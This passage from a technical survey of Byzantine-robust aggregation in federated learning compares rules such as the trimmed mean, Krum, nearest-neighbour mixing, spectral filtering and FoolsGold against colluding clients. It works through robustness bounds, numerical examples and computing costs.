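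A lower bound on κ* is easy to find because any example input gives one. An upper bound is harder because it requires a proof that covers every possible input. Any κ for which (f, κ)-robustness has been proved is an upper bound on κ*, and f/(n − 2f) is a lower bound for every rule.

Bareilles and colleagues object that earlier coefficients described as tight were loose. Allouah and colleagues called their analysis tight, but in their appendix they claim this only in order of magnitude, and their summary table omits numerical constants, which can matter a lot. For Krum, a rule that returns the single update closest to its neighbours, the expression in the table gives 1.33 when 4 of 20 clients collude, while the theorem behind it gives 8.

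The new analysis narrows this range. For Krum in the same case, it lowers the upper bound slightly, to 7.8, and gives an example showing that κ* is at least 1.29, well above the general minimum of 1/3. The two bounds still differ by a factor of six, so for now κ* is more useful as a definition than as a known number. Bareilles and colleagues leave open the problem of computing or tightly bounding κ* for several other classical rules, including the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. One rule may have a lower published κ than another simply because it has a better proof.

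Different papers also use κ for different quantities. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) doesn't square the distance, and its coefficient for the geometric median with 4 of 20 clients colluding is 2.67. Allouah and colleagues do square it, and get 7.11, the square of 2.67, from essentially the same proof.

### What κ leaves out

Because κ describes the worst possible input, it may not reflect large improvements on the inputs that occur in practice. In the digit experiment, Allouah and colleagues tested the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values in each coordinate before averaging. Its lowest accuracy across the five attacks was 27%, but this rose to 79% when they first replaced each update with an average of its nearest neighbours. The improvement was this large even though the trimmed mean alone has a κ of the best possible order. They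 suggest that an average-case analysis could explain it.

The definition also gives every client equal weight, as *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) notes. If the server weights clients by the amount of data they hold, a single client's weight can exceed the breakdown point. In Malkani's skin-lesion experiment, one centre held 53.4% of the training images, so a weighted median returned essentially that centre's update regardless of the other five. When that centre attacked, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing.

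κ measures the distance to the mean of the remaining benign updates, so it doesn't count the harm from losing the data that a compromised client would otherwise have contributed. This harm can be larger than the damage from the attack. Malkani separated the two by repeating the training without the attacking centre. With the largest skin-lesion centre as the attacker, the unweighted median's accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points because that centre's data were missing and by 3.8 points because of the malicious updates.

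Another limitation is that κ describes a single round. Researchers can check whether a rule is (f, κ)-robust without analysing the training process, which Farhadkhani and colleagues present as an advantage of their earlier definition. But we can't tell from κ whether the errors from successive rounds cancel or accumulate. Theorems about a whole training run, such as those of Ruan and colleagues, need further assumptions about the loss and the benign clients' data, and the error they allow grows with κ.

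Finally, V adds up the variance over all coordinates. If a model has a million parameters and benign updates have a standard deviation of 0.001 in each one, the total variance is 1,000,000 × 0.001² = 1, so even a rule with κ = 1/3 may return an aggregate 0.58 away from the benign mean. The definition allows this whole error to fall on one parameter, where it would be 580 times the benign standard deviation. An attacker could use such an error to plant a backdoor that depends on only a few parameters. Rules that handle each coordinate separately can protect better against this. If such a rule has κ = 1/3 in every coordinate, the error in each parameter is at most 0.00058, and Allouah and colleagues prove that the same κ then holds for the whole vector.

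## Medians, trimmed means, distance-based selection and mixing

Most robust aggregation rules either treat each coordinate of the updates separately or compare whole updates by distance. Coordinate-wise rules limit how far a colluding group can shift any one coordinate, however extreme its values are. Distance-based rules can ignore a group far from the benign updates, but they have trouble with a tight cluster close to them, because identical updates look like strong agreement.

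### Sorting each coordinate

The coordinate-wise median sorts the n clients' values for each coordinate and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if n is even. It can be computed without knowing how many clients collude. If f clients collude, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards the f highest and f lowest values in each coordinate and averages the other n − 2f. With 4 colluding clients out of 20, it averages the 12 middle values.

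A colluding cluster can affect the median or the trimmed mean only by changing the ranks of the benign values. If all 4 colluding values are higher than the 16 benign ones, the median moves from between the 8th and 9th benign values to between the 10th and 11th. The trimmed mean discards the 4 colluding values and the 4 lowest benign values, so it returns the average of the 12 highest benign values, and raising the colluding values further changes neither result.

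### Comparing whole updates

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Each update pulls on it equally regardless of distance, so a client gains nothing by sending a longer vector in the same direction. In one dimension, it is the ordinary median.

Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its n − f nearest updates, including itself at distance zero, and returns the update with the lowest score. With 20 clients and 4 colluders, each score covers 16 updates. If all 4 colluders send the same vector, four of the distances in each colluder's score are zero, and only the 12 nearest benign updates can add to it.

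MultiKrum computes the same scores as Krum but averages the m lowest-scoring updates. Krum is the special case m = 1, and m = n − f keeps as many updates as there are benign clients. Nobody had proved MultiKrum robust before Bareilles and colleagues did, but they list more than ten papers in which practitioners appear to prefer it to Krum.

Minimum-diameter averaging examines every set of n − f updates and averages the one with the smallest diameter, where a set's diameter is the largest distance between any two of its members. The average includes a cluster of colluding updates whenever replacing some benign updates with that cluster reduces the set's diameter.

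Bulyan adds a coordinate-wise step to a rule such as Krum. It applies Krum repeatedly, removing the chosen update each time, until it has n − 2f updates. In each coordinate, it then averages the n − 4f values closest to the median of those updates. It includes this second step because a distance sums over all coordinates, so an update can be close overall but far off in one of them. Bulyan needs n to be at least 4f + 3. With 20 clients and 4 colluders, this condition is just met, and Bulyan averages only 4 values per coordinate. If Krum selects all 4 colluders, they can supply all 4 values only in coordinates where they are closer to the median than all 8 selected benign updates.

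### Sixteen benign values and four identical ones

Suppose each update is a single number and the 16 benign clients send 1, 2, …, 16. The benign mean is 8.5 and the standard deviation is 4.6. The table gives each rule's output when the 4 colluding clients all send 10.5, all send 16 or all send 1,000.

| Rule | Colluders send 10.5 | Colluders send 16 | Colluders send 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 8.9 | 10 | 206.8 |
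| Median (also the geometric median) | 10.25 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 9.2 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Krum | 10.5 | 12 | 8 or 9 |
| MultiKrum, m = 16 | 9.75 | 11.9 | 8.5 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 7.5 to 10.5 (tie) | 11.9 | 8.5 |

Krum returns a colluding value in the first column. Each colluder scores 143, the sum of the squared distances from 10.5 to the benign values 5 to 16. The lowest-scoring benign clients, which sent 10 and 11, score 147. Each is close to the four colluders, but no other client sent the same value.

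In the second column, Krum returns 12, a benign value that the colluders have made look central. Its score is 234 because the four colluders replace more distant benign values among its nearest neighbours. Without the colluders, Krum would have returned 8 or 9. Checking whether the chosen update came from a benign client would therefore not show whether the colluders had influenced the choice.

MultiKrum and minimum-diameter averaging both do badly in the second column because the five clients at 16 form a dense block. Both rules keep that block and drop the benign values 1 to 4.

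Plain averaging beats every robust rule when the colluders send 16. Its error is 1.5, compared with 2 for the median and trimmed mean and about 3.4 for MultiKrum. The robust rules are worthwhile because averaging has no limit on its error in the case shown in the third column. If a server could rule out extreme updates by other means, a robust rule might do more harm than good against a cluster that stays within the benign range.

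### Krum in many dimensions

In one dimension, some benign clients are always close to the mean and compete strongly with a colluder for selection. This is less true of long vectors, because independent random errors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The benign updates are therefore all about the same distance from their mean, and the distances between pairs of them are also about equal.

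Suppose 16 benign updates are exactly equidistant and have a total variance of 1. The squared distance between any two is 32/15, or about 2.13, so each benign update has a score of 15 × 32/15 = 32. Four identical colluding updates lie at a distance r from the benign mean, in a direction perpendicular to all the benign errors. Each colluding update is at a squared distance of 1 + r² from every benign update, so its score is 12(1 + r²). This is below the benign score of 32 when r² is less than 5/3. Krum can therefore return an update chosen by the colluders that is almost 1.29 standard deviations from the benign mean.

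The other rules do much better here. MultiKrum with m = 16 averages the 4 colluding updates with 12 benign ones, which reduces the error to about 0.34 standard deviations. The geometric median moves by at most 1/√15 ≈ 0.26, however far away the colluding cluster is, because at that point the 16 benign updates balance the colluders' total pull of 4.

### Coefficients for 20 clients and 4 colluders

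With f = 4 colluders among n = 20 clients, no rule can have a robustness coefficient κ* below f/(n − 2f) = 1/3. In the next table, the published bounds for the trimmed mean and the two medians come from Allouah and colleagues, and those for Krum and MultiKrum come from Bareilles and colleagues. The last column gives the range that remains after applying the short arguments below the table.

| Rule | Upper bound (formula) | Upper bound (value) | Lower bound | Narrower range |
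|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 2.67 | 0.33 | exactly 0.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 7.11 | 1 | 1.29 to 1.67 |
| Geometric median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 7.11 | 1 | 1.29 to 7.11 |
| Krum | (1 + √2)²(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 7.77 | 1.29 | 1.67 to 7.77 |
| MultiKrum, m = n − f | given in the text | 4.43 | 1.33 | 1.33 to 2.58 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | – | – | 0.33 | 1.67 to 8 |

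MultiKrum's published upper bound is

((n − f)/(n − 2f)) × (√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f))².

**Trimmed mean.** Raising one client's value never lowers the trimmed mean, so colluders do the most damage by all sending very high values or all sending very low ones. With f colluders among n clients, the output is then the mean of n − 2f of the n − f benign values. The mean of a fraction q of a set of numbers differs from the mean of the whole set by at most √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations. Here q = (n − 2f)/(n − f), so the squared error relative to the benign mean is at most f/(n − 2f) times the benign variance, which is the minimum for any rule. The same coefficient holds for the whole vector, so no rule does better than the coordinate-wise trimmed mean by this measure. For 4 colluders out of 20 clients, the published constant is eight times this coefficient.

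**Median.** At least 10 of the 20 values are at or above the median, and at least 6 of those come from the 16 benign clients. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the median is then at most √(10/6) standard deviations above the benign mean, which gives an upper bound on the squared error of 1.67 times the benign variance. For the lower bound, suppose 9 benign clients send 0 while the other 7 and all 4 colluders send 1. The median is 1 because 11 of the 20 clients sent it, but the benign mean is 0.44, so the squared error is 1.29 times the benign variance. Bareilles and colleagues use this arrangement for Krum, but the geometric median also returns 1.

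The equidistant updates in the previous example raise Krum's lower bound from 1.29 to 5/3. The same arrangement gives a lower bound of n/(n − 2f) for any n and f.

**MultiKrum.** Bareilles and colleagues derive their lower bound from an example in which colluders displace a benign minority. Twelve benign clients send 0, four benign clients send −1, and four colluders send a value just under 1. The colluders are slightly closer to the majority than the benign minority is, so MultiKrum keeps them and drops the minority. The output is 0.25, while the benign mean is −0.25.

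Their upper bound can be lowered to 2.58. The proof treats the errors of the benign updates that MultiKrum keeps as though they could all add up. But the deviations of all the benign updates from their mean sum to zero, so the kept updates' deviations and the dropped updates' deviations have equal and opposite sums. With m = n − f, MultiKrum drops at most f benign updates. The same proof gives the new bound when it uses these facts.

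It isn't clear whether m = n − f is the best choice. With m = 12, MultiKrum no longer has to keep the cluster in the example, and the published lower bound falls to 1/3, but the published upper bound rises to about 6.2.

**Minimum-diameter averaging.** Allouah and colleagues report how much computation this rule requires but give no coefficient. A single benign outlier can cause the rule to select a cluster of colluders. Suppose 15 benign updates are almost exactly at 0, one is at 1, and 4 colluders are slightly less than 1 away from 0 on the opposite side. A set that contains the colluders but not the outlier can then have a smaller diameter than the benign set. The rule keeps all 4 colluders and drops the outlier and 3 other benign updates, for a squared error of 1.67 times the variance. In general, this arrangement gives a coefficient of at least (f + 1)²/(n − f − 1), and a simple distance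 bound shows that the coefficient is at most 8f²/(n − f). Both expressions grow with the size of the system if the share of colluders stays the same. With 40 colluders out of 200, the coefficient is at least 10.6.

### What happens when the share is small

Not every rule guarantees that a small colluding group will have little influence. The trimmed mean's coefficient, f/(n − 2f), shrinks to zero as the group's share of clients does, but the coefficients of the median, the geometric median and Krum do not.

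Allouah and colleagues prove this by splitting the benign clients into two equal groups. Suppose 10 benign clients send −1, 10 send 1, and a single colluder sends 1. The benign mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, but all three rules return 1 because the colluder gives that value a majority. With 500 benign clients in each group, the colluder is only about 0.1% of the total, but the error is still one standard deviation. The trimmed mean returns about 0.05 with groups of 10 and about 0.001 with groups of 500.

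Another problem with Krum is that it returns a single client's update. When benign updates are long vectors with independent errors, each is about a standard deviation from the mean. Krum therefore has an error of about that size even if no client colludes, whereas averaging would cancel most of it.

MultiKrum avoids this problem by averaging. The published bounds don't establish whether its coefficient vanishes as f/n goes to 0, since the upper bound tends to 1 and the lower bound to 0. For m = n − f and small f/n, the tighter upper bound is about 5.8f/n and the lower bound is about 4f/n, so the coefficient shrinks in proportion to f/n. This fits with practitioners preferring MultiKrum to Krum.

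Minimum-diameter averaging differs from all of these because its coefficient depends on f²/n. The coefficient vanishes if f stays fixed as n grows, but a small f/n alone doesn't guarantee a small coefficient.

### Nearest neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues propose a way to repair rules whose coefficients don't vanish. The procedure, nearest neighbour mixing, has three steps:

1. For each of the n updates, the server finds the n − f updates nearest to it, including the update itself.
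2. It replaces the update with the mean of those n − f updates.
3. It applies an ordinary rule, such as the median or Krum, to the n mixed updates.

Mixing works because any two sets of n − f clients largely overlap. For a benign update x, the set of its n − f nearest neighbours and the set of all n − f benign updates each contain at most f updates that the other lacks, and only these contribute to the difference between the two means. Any colluders among the neighbours can't be very far from x either, since each has displaced a benign update that was at least as far away. The mixed update's squared distance from the benign mean is therefore at most 4f/(n − f) times the average squared distance from x to the benign updates.

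Averaged over all benign x, that last quantity is twice the variance V. The mixed benign updates are therefore at an average squared distance of at most

(8f/(n − f)) × V

from the original benign mean. This single bound covers both the variance of the mixed updates and any shift in their mean. If the rule in step 3 has coefficient κ, the whole procedure has a coefficient of at most

(8f/(n − f)) × (κ + 1).

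For any rule with bounded κ, such as the median, the geometric median or Krum, the new coefficient is of order f/n, which is the best possible order, although the constant is not optimal.

Because of the constant in the factor 8f/(n − f), mixing improves the published bounds for these rules only when fewer than about a tenth of the clients collude. With 10 colluders out of 1,000, the bound for the geometric median falls from 4.1 to 0.41. With 1 out of 20 it falls from 4.5 to 2.3. With 2 out of 20 it rises slightly, from 5.1 to 5.4, and with 4 out of 20 it more than doubles, because the factor is then 2. Mixing nevertheless raised accuracy in most of the digit tests of Allouah and colleagues, where 4 of 17 clients were Byzantine, so the worst-case bound is probably pessimistic for many real updates.

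When the colluders send 1,000 in the example with the numbers 1 to 16, the 16 nearest neighbours of every benign value are the 16 benign values, so mixing replaces each benign value with their mean, 8.5. The colluders' values become 258, and the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return 8.5 when applied to the mixed values.

If the colluders send 16, mixing cuts the variance of the benign values from 21.25 to about 2.6, but it also blends the colluders' values into some of them and raises their mean from 8.5 to about 10. Ten of the 20 mixed values, including all four colluders', are 11.9. The median rises from 10.5 without mixing to between 11.5 and 11.9, depending on how the server breaks ties.

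### Random buckets

Bucketing, from the earlier paper *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, also averages updates before applying a rule, but groups them at random. The server shuffles the n updates, divides them into buckets of size s, averages each bucket and applies the rule to the n/s averages. An average of s randomly chosen benign updates has about 1/s of the variance of a single update.

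This reduction holds only on average over the shuffles. Allouah and colleagues point out that a shuffle can place similar updates in the same bucket, in which case averaging may not reduce the spread. For example, if 20 clients send ten different values, with two clients sending each value, and the shuffle puts every matching pair in the same bucket, the ten bucket averages are as spread out as the original updates. Nearest neighbour mixing involves no random choice, so its bound holds in every round.

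Bucketing can also increase the colluders' share, because one colluder is enough to control a bucket's average. With buckets of two, 4 colluders among 20 clients can contaminate 4 of the 10 buckets, which raises their share from 20% to 40%. This happens in 69% of shuffles. The smallest possible coefficient is 2 for 4 bad inputs out of 10, compared with 1/3 for 4 out of 20, and halving the variance doesn't make up for this sixfold increase. Buckets also have to be smaller than n/(2f), or the colluders could contaminate half of them and no guarantee would be possible.

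Bucketing is more attractive when colluders are rare, since the server can then use larger buckets and most will still contain no colluders. Even then, a long training run will include some unlucky shuffles, and Allouah and colleagues argue that these rounds give attackers their best chances. They trained an image classifier with 2 attackers among 17 clients and measured the distance between the aggregate and the benign average at every step, in benign standard deviations. This distance was consistently smaller and steadier with mixing than with bucketing.

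### When all clients draw from the same data

The median fails in rather contrived arrangements, where the benign clients are split into two groups. Such splits are unlikely if every client's data come from the same source, and one can then prove much more. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed gradient descent with the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean for n clients that each hold N examples drawn independently from one distribution, with a share α of the clients Byzantine.

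For strongly convex losses (those with at least a minimum curvature everywhere), they bound the distance between the trained parameters and the best possible ones. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, the bounds are

trimmed mean: α/√N + 1/√(nN)

median: α/√N + 1/√(nN) + 1/N.

A benign client's gradient is an average over N examples, so its random error is about 1/√N. The first term is this error multiplied by the group's share, and the second is the ordinary statistical error from having nN examples in total. Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than the sum of these two terms, so the trimmed mean is optimal up to the omitted factors.

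The median has an extra term because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. Averaging over N examples reduces the asymmetry in a client's gradient but does not remove it, which leaves a gap of order 1/N between the median and the mean. The term doesn't matter if each client has at least about as many examples as there are clients.

With 20 clients, 100 examples each and α = 0.2, the three terms are 0.02, 0.022 and 0.01. Increasing the number of clients to 2,000 at the same α cuts only the second term, to 0.0022. Keeping 20 clients but increasing the examples per client to 10,000 cuts all three, to 0.002, 0.0022 and 0.0001. More data per client therefore weakens the colluding group by making benign updates more alike, while adding clients weakens it only if the group's share falls.

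The first term is proportional to α, which is much better than the worst-case coefficient suggests. That coefficient is of order α, so it allows a squared error of order α and an error of order √α. When α is 1%, this is the difference between 0.01 and 0.1 standard deviations. The improvement comes from assumptions about the shape of the benign distribution. For the median, Yin and colleagues assume that the gradients have bounded variance and bounded skewness. For the trimmed mean, they make the stronger assumption that extreme values of each coordinate become exponentially rare. These conditions make the values near the middle dense enough that a small change in ranks changes the output only slightly.

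The trimmed mean also requires the server to choose how much to trim, while the median does not. The trimmed fraction at each end has to be at least α, but trimming far more than that weakens the bound. Yin and colleagues regard the two rules as complementary. In their test with 2 of 40 clients training on altered digit labels, both rules recovered most of the accuracy that plain averaging lost.

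The theorem for the median holds only if the number of clients is several times larger than the number of parameters, d, and the trimmed mean's error bound grows in proportion to d. Neither guarantee is much use for a neural network with a million parameters and 20 clients. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on d may not be optimal and leave the question open.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that under the weaker assumption that the variance of the gradients in any single direction is at most σ², the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean have a worst-case error of order σ√(αd). The best possible error is of order σ√α, which the paper's own estimators reach. For a million parameters, the gap is a factor of 1,000. This is consistent with the trimmed mean's optimal coefficient, because κ* compares the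 error with the variance summed over all coordinates, which can be as large as dσ².

### Computing cost

Allouah and colleagues compare how the rules' running times grow with the number of clients n and the number of parameters d.

| Rule | Operations, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | dn |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | dn log n |
| Geometric median, to accuracy ε | dn + d/ε² |
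| Krum and MultiKrum | dn² |
| Nearest neighbour mixing | dn², plus the cost of the rule that follows |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | dn² + n² × (number of ways to choose f clients out of n) |

All the rules with an n² term compare every pair of updates. This hardly matters for 20 hospitals, but for 1,000 phones and a million parameters it takes about a trillion operations per round, compared with a billion for the median. Approximate nearest-neighbour searches could reduce the computation needed for mixing, though the bound above assumes exact neighbours. Bulyan can reuse the distances from its first pass, so it also needs close to dn² operations when d is much larger than n.

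Minimum-diameter averaging quickly becomes impractical as the number of clients grows. With 4 colluders among 20 clients, it has to consider 4,845 sets, which is easy, but with 20 colluders among 100 clients, it has to consider about 5 × 10²⁰.

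## Using the group's common direction to detect it

A colluding group moves the model furthest when its updates all point the same way, but this also gives the full set of updates unusually high variance along that direction. The server can measure this variance without knowing which clients collude, and the variance limits how far the group can have shifted the average. Other methods score each client by how closely its update agrees with other clients' updates, or with an update the server computes on trusted data.

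### Variance along a shared direction

The variance of the updates in a given direction is the variance of their projections onto it, which are one number per client. The covariance matrix determines this variance for every direction. Its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the largest variance in any direction, and the corresponding eigenvector gives that direction.

Let Δ be the gap between the group's mean update and the benign mean. Then

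covariance of all updates = (1 − α) × benign covariance + α × group covariance + α(1 − α)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds α(1 − α)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. The first two terms can't be negative in any direction, so α(1 − α)‖Δ‖² is at most λ. Under plain averaging the group shifts the result by α‖Δ‖, which gives

shift ≤ √(αλ/(1 − α)).

When 4 of 20 clients collude, the shift is at most half of √λ for any benign data and any number of parameters. The server can compute λ from the updates it receives, so it only has to assume an upper limit on α.

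*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) tightens the bound by subtracting the part of λ that the benign updates account for. If the benign updates have a variance of 1 in every direction, λ = 1 and α = 0.2, then the benign updates account for 0.8 of λ. That leaves 0.2 for the group and lowers the limit on the shift from 0.5 to 0.22.

Checking each update's distance from the mean isn't enough to detect collusion. Suppose there are 100,000 clients and 10,000 parameters, and each parameter has a variance of 1 across benign updates. A typical benign update is then about 100 away from the mean, so 20,000 colluding updates at that distance would each look ordinary. If they share a direction, however, they shift the average by 20 and raise the variance along that direction to about 1,600. If they pointed in random directions, the variance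 would stay at about 1 and wouldn't reveal them, but their errors would mostly cancel in the average. The server therefore needs to find only the bad updates that share a direction.

### The filtering algorithm

Spectral filtering turns this argument into an aggregation rule. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) describes a simple version:

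1. Give every update the same weight.
2. Compute the weighted mean and the direction in which the weighted updates vary most.
3. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, return the weighted mean.
4. Otherwise, score each update by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, reduce the weights of high-scoring updates and go back to step 2.

Suppose that, along the direction of largest variance, 8 benign updates are at 1, 8 are at −1 and 4 colluding updates are at 5. The mean is 1 and the variance is 4.8. The scores (squared distances from the mean) are 0, 4 and 16. If the server reduces each weight by the fraction score/16, the colluders lose all their weight and the benign clients at −1 lose a quarter of theirs. The mean falls to 0.14 and the variance to 0.98, so the filter stops if its threshold is 1.

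In this example, the colluders lose twice as much total weight as the benign clients. Colluders typically lose more when the variance is far above what the benign updates alone would produce, because most of the total score then comes from the colluders.

The proof in Diakonikolas and Kane assumes that the benign updates are stable. When these updates are scaled so that their true variance is 1 in every direction, they are (ε, δ)-stable if deleting any fraction ε of them leaves a mean within δ of the true mean and a variance within δ²/ε of 1 in every direction. The filter needs this property because it discards some benign updates along with the colluding ones. The distance between its output and the true mean is then at most a constant multiple of δ.

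The size of δ depends on the benign distribution. If the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the error is of order σ√α. If the server also knows the benign covariance and extreme updates are as rare as in a Gaussian distribution, the error is of order σα√log(1/α). When 1% of the clients collude, these errors are 0.1σ and 0.02σ, ignoring constants. Up to those constants, no algorithm can do better under the same assumptions.

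One version of the filter deletes updates at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores. Its basic theorem guarantees success with probability only 2/3, which would be little use in a training run with thousands of rounds. Reducing weights, as in step 4, is deterministic but can take more passes. On real datasets, the random version usually finished within a few passes.

### Many parameters and few clients

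The filter's guarantee depends on the largest variance in any single direction, while κ uses the total variance over all coordinates. If d parameters vary independently with standard deviation s, the largest variance is about s² with enough clients, however large d is. The geometric median has the same weakness as the coordinate-wise rules. Its error can grow with √d even with unlimited data, according to Diakonikolas and Kane. In the simulations in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), the error of earlier methods grew with the number of dimensions, while the filter's error was almost indistinguishable from ordinary sampling noise.

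Much of this advantage disappears when parameters far outnumber clients. The updates of n clients can vary in at most n − 1 directions, and all their variance falls in those few directions, so the largest variance, λ, is at least about ds²/n even if nobody colludes. With a million parameters and 20 clients, λ is at least about 50,000s², and the limit on the group's shift is at least 112s instead of 0.5s. The proof for benign updates with bounded variance requires about d/α clients, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is 5 million for a million parameters and α = 0.2. Fewer clients are needed if they train only an adapter, a small set of weights added to a language model.

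A filter can still be useful with 20 clients if benign variation is spread evenly. In the previous section's example, 16 benign updates are equidistant with a total variance of 1, and 4 identical colluding updates are at distance r from the benign mean, in a direction perpendicular to the benign variation. The benign updates contribute 0.8/15 = 0.053 to the variance in each of 15 directions, while the colluders contribute 0.16r² in the perpendicular direction. That direction has the largest variance once r exceeds 0.58 standard deviations, and one pass of the filter then removes all the colluders. If r is smaller, the filter may miss them, but they shift the average by at most 0.12 standard deviations. In the same arrangement, Krum can return an update 1.29 standard deviations from the benign mean.

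In a real system, benign clients' updates may vary much more in some directions than in others, and a group that pushes along a high-variation direction is harder to detect. Four hospitals that treat a rare disease produce the same ΔΔᵀ term as four colluders, so the filter may remove the hospitals.

*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) tested filters adapted to small samples. Their estimates came close to the mean of the clean samples, at least when the number of dimensions and the share of outliers were fairly small. But the tests assumed a known covariance and gave the algorithms the true share of outliers, and a server usually knows neither. When the adversary deleted samples instead of adding them, no method beat the plain average. This last result matters if attackers take over existing clients, because those clients' honest updates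 disappear.

The server also has to choose the filter's threshold without knowing how much the benign updates vary. *Communication-efficient distributed eigenspace estimation with arbitrary node failures* (2022) uses a filter to combine estimates from many machines, some of which may send anything. The filter stops when the largest variance is below 18 times an assumed upper limit on the benign variance, so its error grows with that limit. For α = 0.2, the covariance bound at this threshold still allows a shift of 2.1 times the assumed standard deviation. If the server knows only a range containing the true variance, a variant of the method achieves an error within a constant factor of the best possible.

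Computing λ is practical because the server doesn't need the full covariance matrix, which has a trillion entries for a million parameters. With 20 clients, it can get the same largest eigenvalue from a 20 × 20 matrix of inner products.

### Trusting agreement or suspecting it

Krum favours updates that are close to many others, on the assumption that benign clients agree. Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold on the opposite assumption. They argue that benign clients have different data, so clients whose updates keep pointing the same way probably belong to one attacker.

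FoolsGold sets the weights in four steps:

1. The server adds up each client's updates from all rounds so far and computes the cosine between every pair of sums. It can restrict the comparison to the parameters with the most influence on the model's output.
2. Each client's similarity is its highest cosine with any other client.
3. If client i has a lower similarity than client j, the server multiplies the cosine between them by the ratio of i's similarity to j's when it sets i's weight. This "pardoning" step protects a benign client that happens to resemble a group of fake ones.
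4. Each client's weight is 1 minus its highest adjusted cosine. The server divides all the weights by the largest one and then pushes them towards 0 or 1. At the default setting, a weight below 0.38 becomes 0 and a weight above 0.62 becomes 1.

FoolsGold doesn't need a limit on the number of fake clients. Fung and colleagues used it to stop an attack on a digit classifier by 990 fake clients when there were only 10 benign ones. MultiKrum failed when more than 33% of the clients were fake, even though it was given their true number. It did especially badly when each benign client had images of only one digit, because the fake clients' updates were then more alike than the benign clients' updates, and MultiKrum removed benign clients instead.

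The convergence theorem shows that training proceeds as if the fake clients were absent if their summed updates approach a common direction and the benign clients differ enough from one another. At the default setting, this means that no two benign clients have ideal updates with a cosine similarity above 0.38. If benign clients are more alike than that, the theorem doesn't bound the fake clients' remaining influence.

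FoolsGold performed worst against a lone attacker, because no other attacker was sending similar updates. In one such test, the backdoor failed but accuracy fell below 80%, because the server had wrongly penalised a benign client and the model failed to recognise many 7s. Combining FoolsGold with MultiKrum, configured for one attacker, stopped a lone attacker and a group of five at the same time.

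Attackers who knew about FoolsGold could hide their similarity when the server compared all the parameters. When the server compared fewer than a tenth of them, chosen for their influence on the output, the same attack almost always failed. With only 1% of the parameters, benign clients began to look like colluders and accuracy fell. Another attack that relied on knowledge of FoolsGold could still succeed, but in one setting it needed at least 10 fake clients for every benign client that opposed it.

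Summing updates over many rounds can also make benign clients look alike. Suppose each benign update consists of a common part of length 1 and independent noise of length 3. The cosine between two clients' updates is about 0.1 in a single round but 0.92 for their sums over 100 rounds, because the noise partly cancels. Fung and colleagues kept attack success below 1% even when all benign clients drew on the same data. However, most of their tests used only updates from the current round, in which noise keeps benign clients further apart.

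The two assumptions can lead to opposite mistakes. Suppose 19 benign clients have a cosine of 0.9 with each other and one attacker has a cosine of 0.1 with each of them. FoolsGold gives the attacker a weight of 1 and every benign client a weight of 0, so the attacker controls the aggregate. Krum would reject the attacker's update if it were also far from the others. With 4 identical colluders among 16 very different benign clients, FoolsGold gives the colluders no weight, while Krum may return one of their updates.

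The updates alone don't show which assumption is right. Close agreement is somewhat suspicious when the clients are hospitals with different specialities, but it is to be expected when they are many phones with similar data. Spectral filtering doesn't require choosing between the assumptions, because it depends on how far the group's mean is from the benign mean, not on how tightly the group agrees.

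Clustering methods usually treat the majority as benign. According to Fung and colleagues, AUROR clusters the changes that clients make to the most important parameters and removes small clusters that are far from the rest. It assumes that most of the changes to each of those parameters come from benign clients, so an attacker who can register enough fake clients can defeat it. FoolsGold doesn't have this weakness, but *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that the number of comparisons FoolsGold makes grows with the square of the number of clients, and that storing the models takes a lot of memory.

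### Penalising excessive agreement

ProDiGy (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) rewards agreement between clients' updates only up to a point, by multiplying a proximity score by a dissimilarity score. The server must know the number of malicious clients, f, which must be less than half of the total, n.

With 20 clients and 4 colluders, the server ranks the other 19 updates by their distance from a given client's update. It skips the nearest 3 and the farthest 4 and adds up the squared distances to the remaining 12. The client's proximity score is 1 divided by this sum. Sending identical updates helps colluders under Krum, but they gain nothing from it here because the server skips the nearest 3.

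The server computes a client's dissimilarity score from the client's update and its 3 nearest neighbours, dividing their standard deviation by the length of their mean. Four identical updates therefore score zero. The server then discards the 4 clients with the lowest products and averages the remaining clients' updates, using the products as weights.

Benign clients can also lose their influence this way. In the earlier example, the benign clients send 1, 2, …, 16 and the 4 colluders all send 16, so five clients send the same value and all five score zero, including the benign one. If the colluders' values differ slightly, their scores are above zero, and the result depends on how their spread compares with that of the benign clients.

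The evidence for ProDiGy is experimental. Ergisi and colleagues tested it on image classification with 10 to 100 clients, of which 10% to 30% were Byzantine. They report that it preserved accuracy in some settings where clients' data differed greatly and other rules failed, and that it had higher worst-case accuracy than the other rules in the remaining settings.

### Learning the weights

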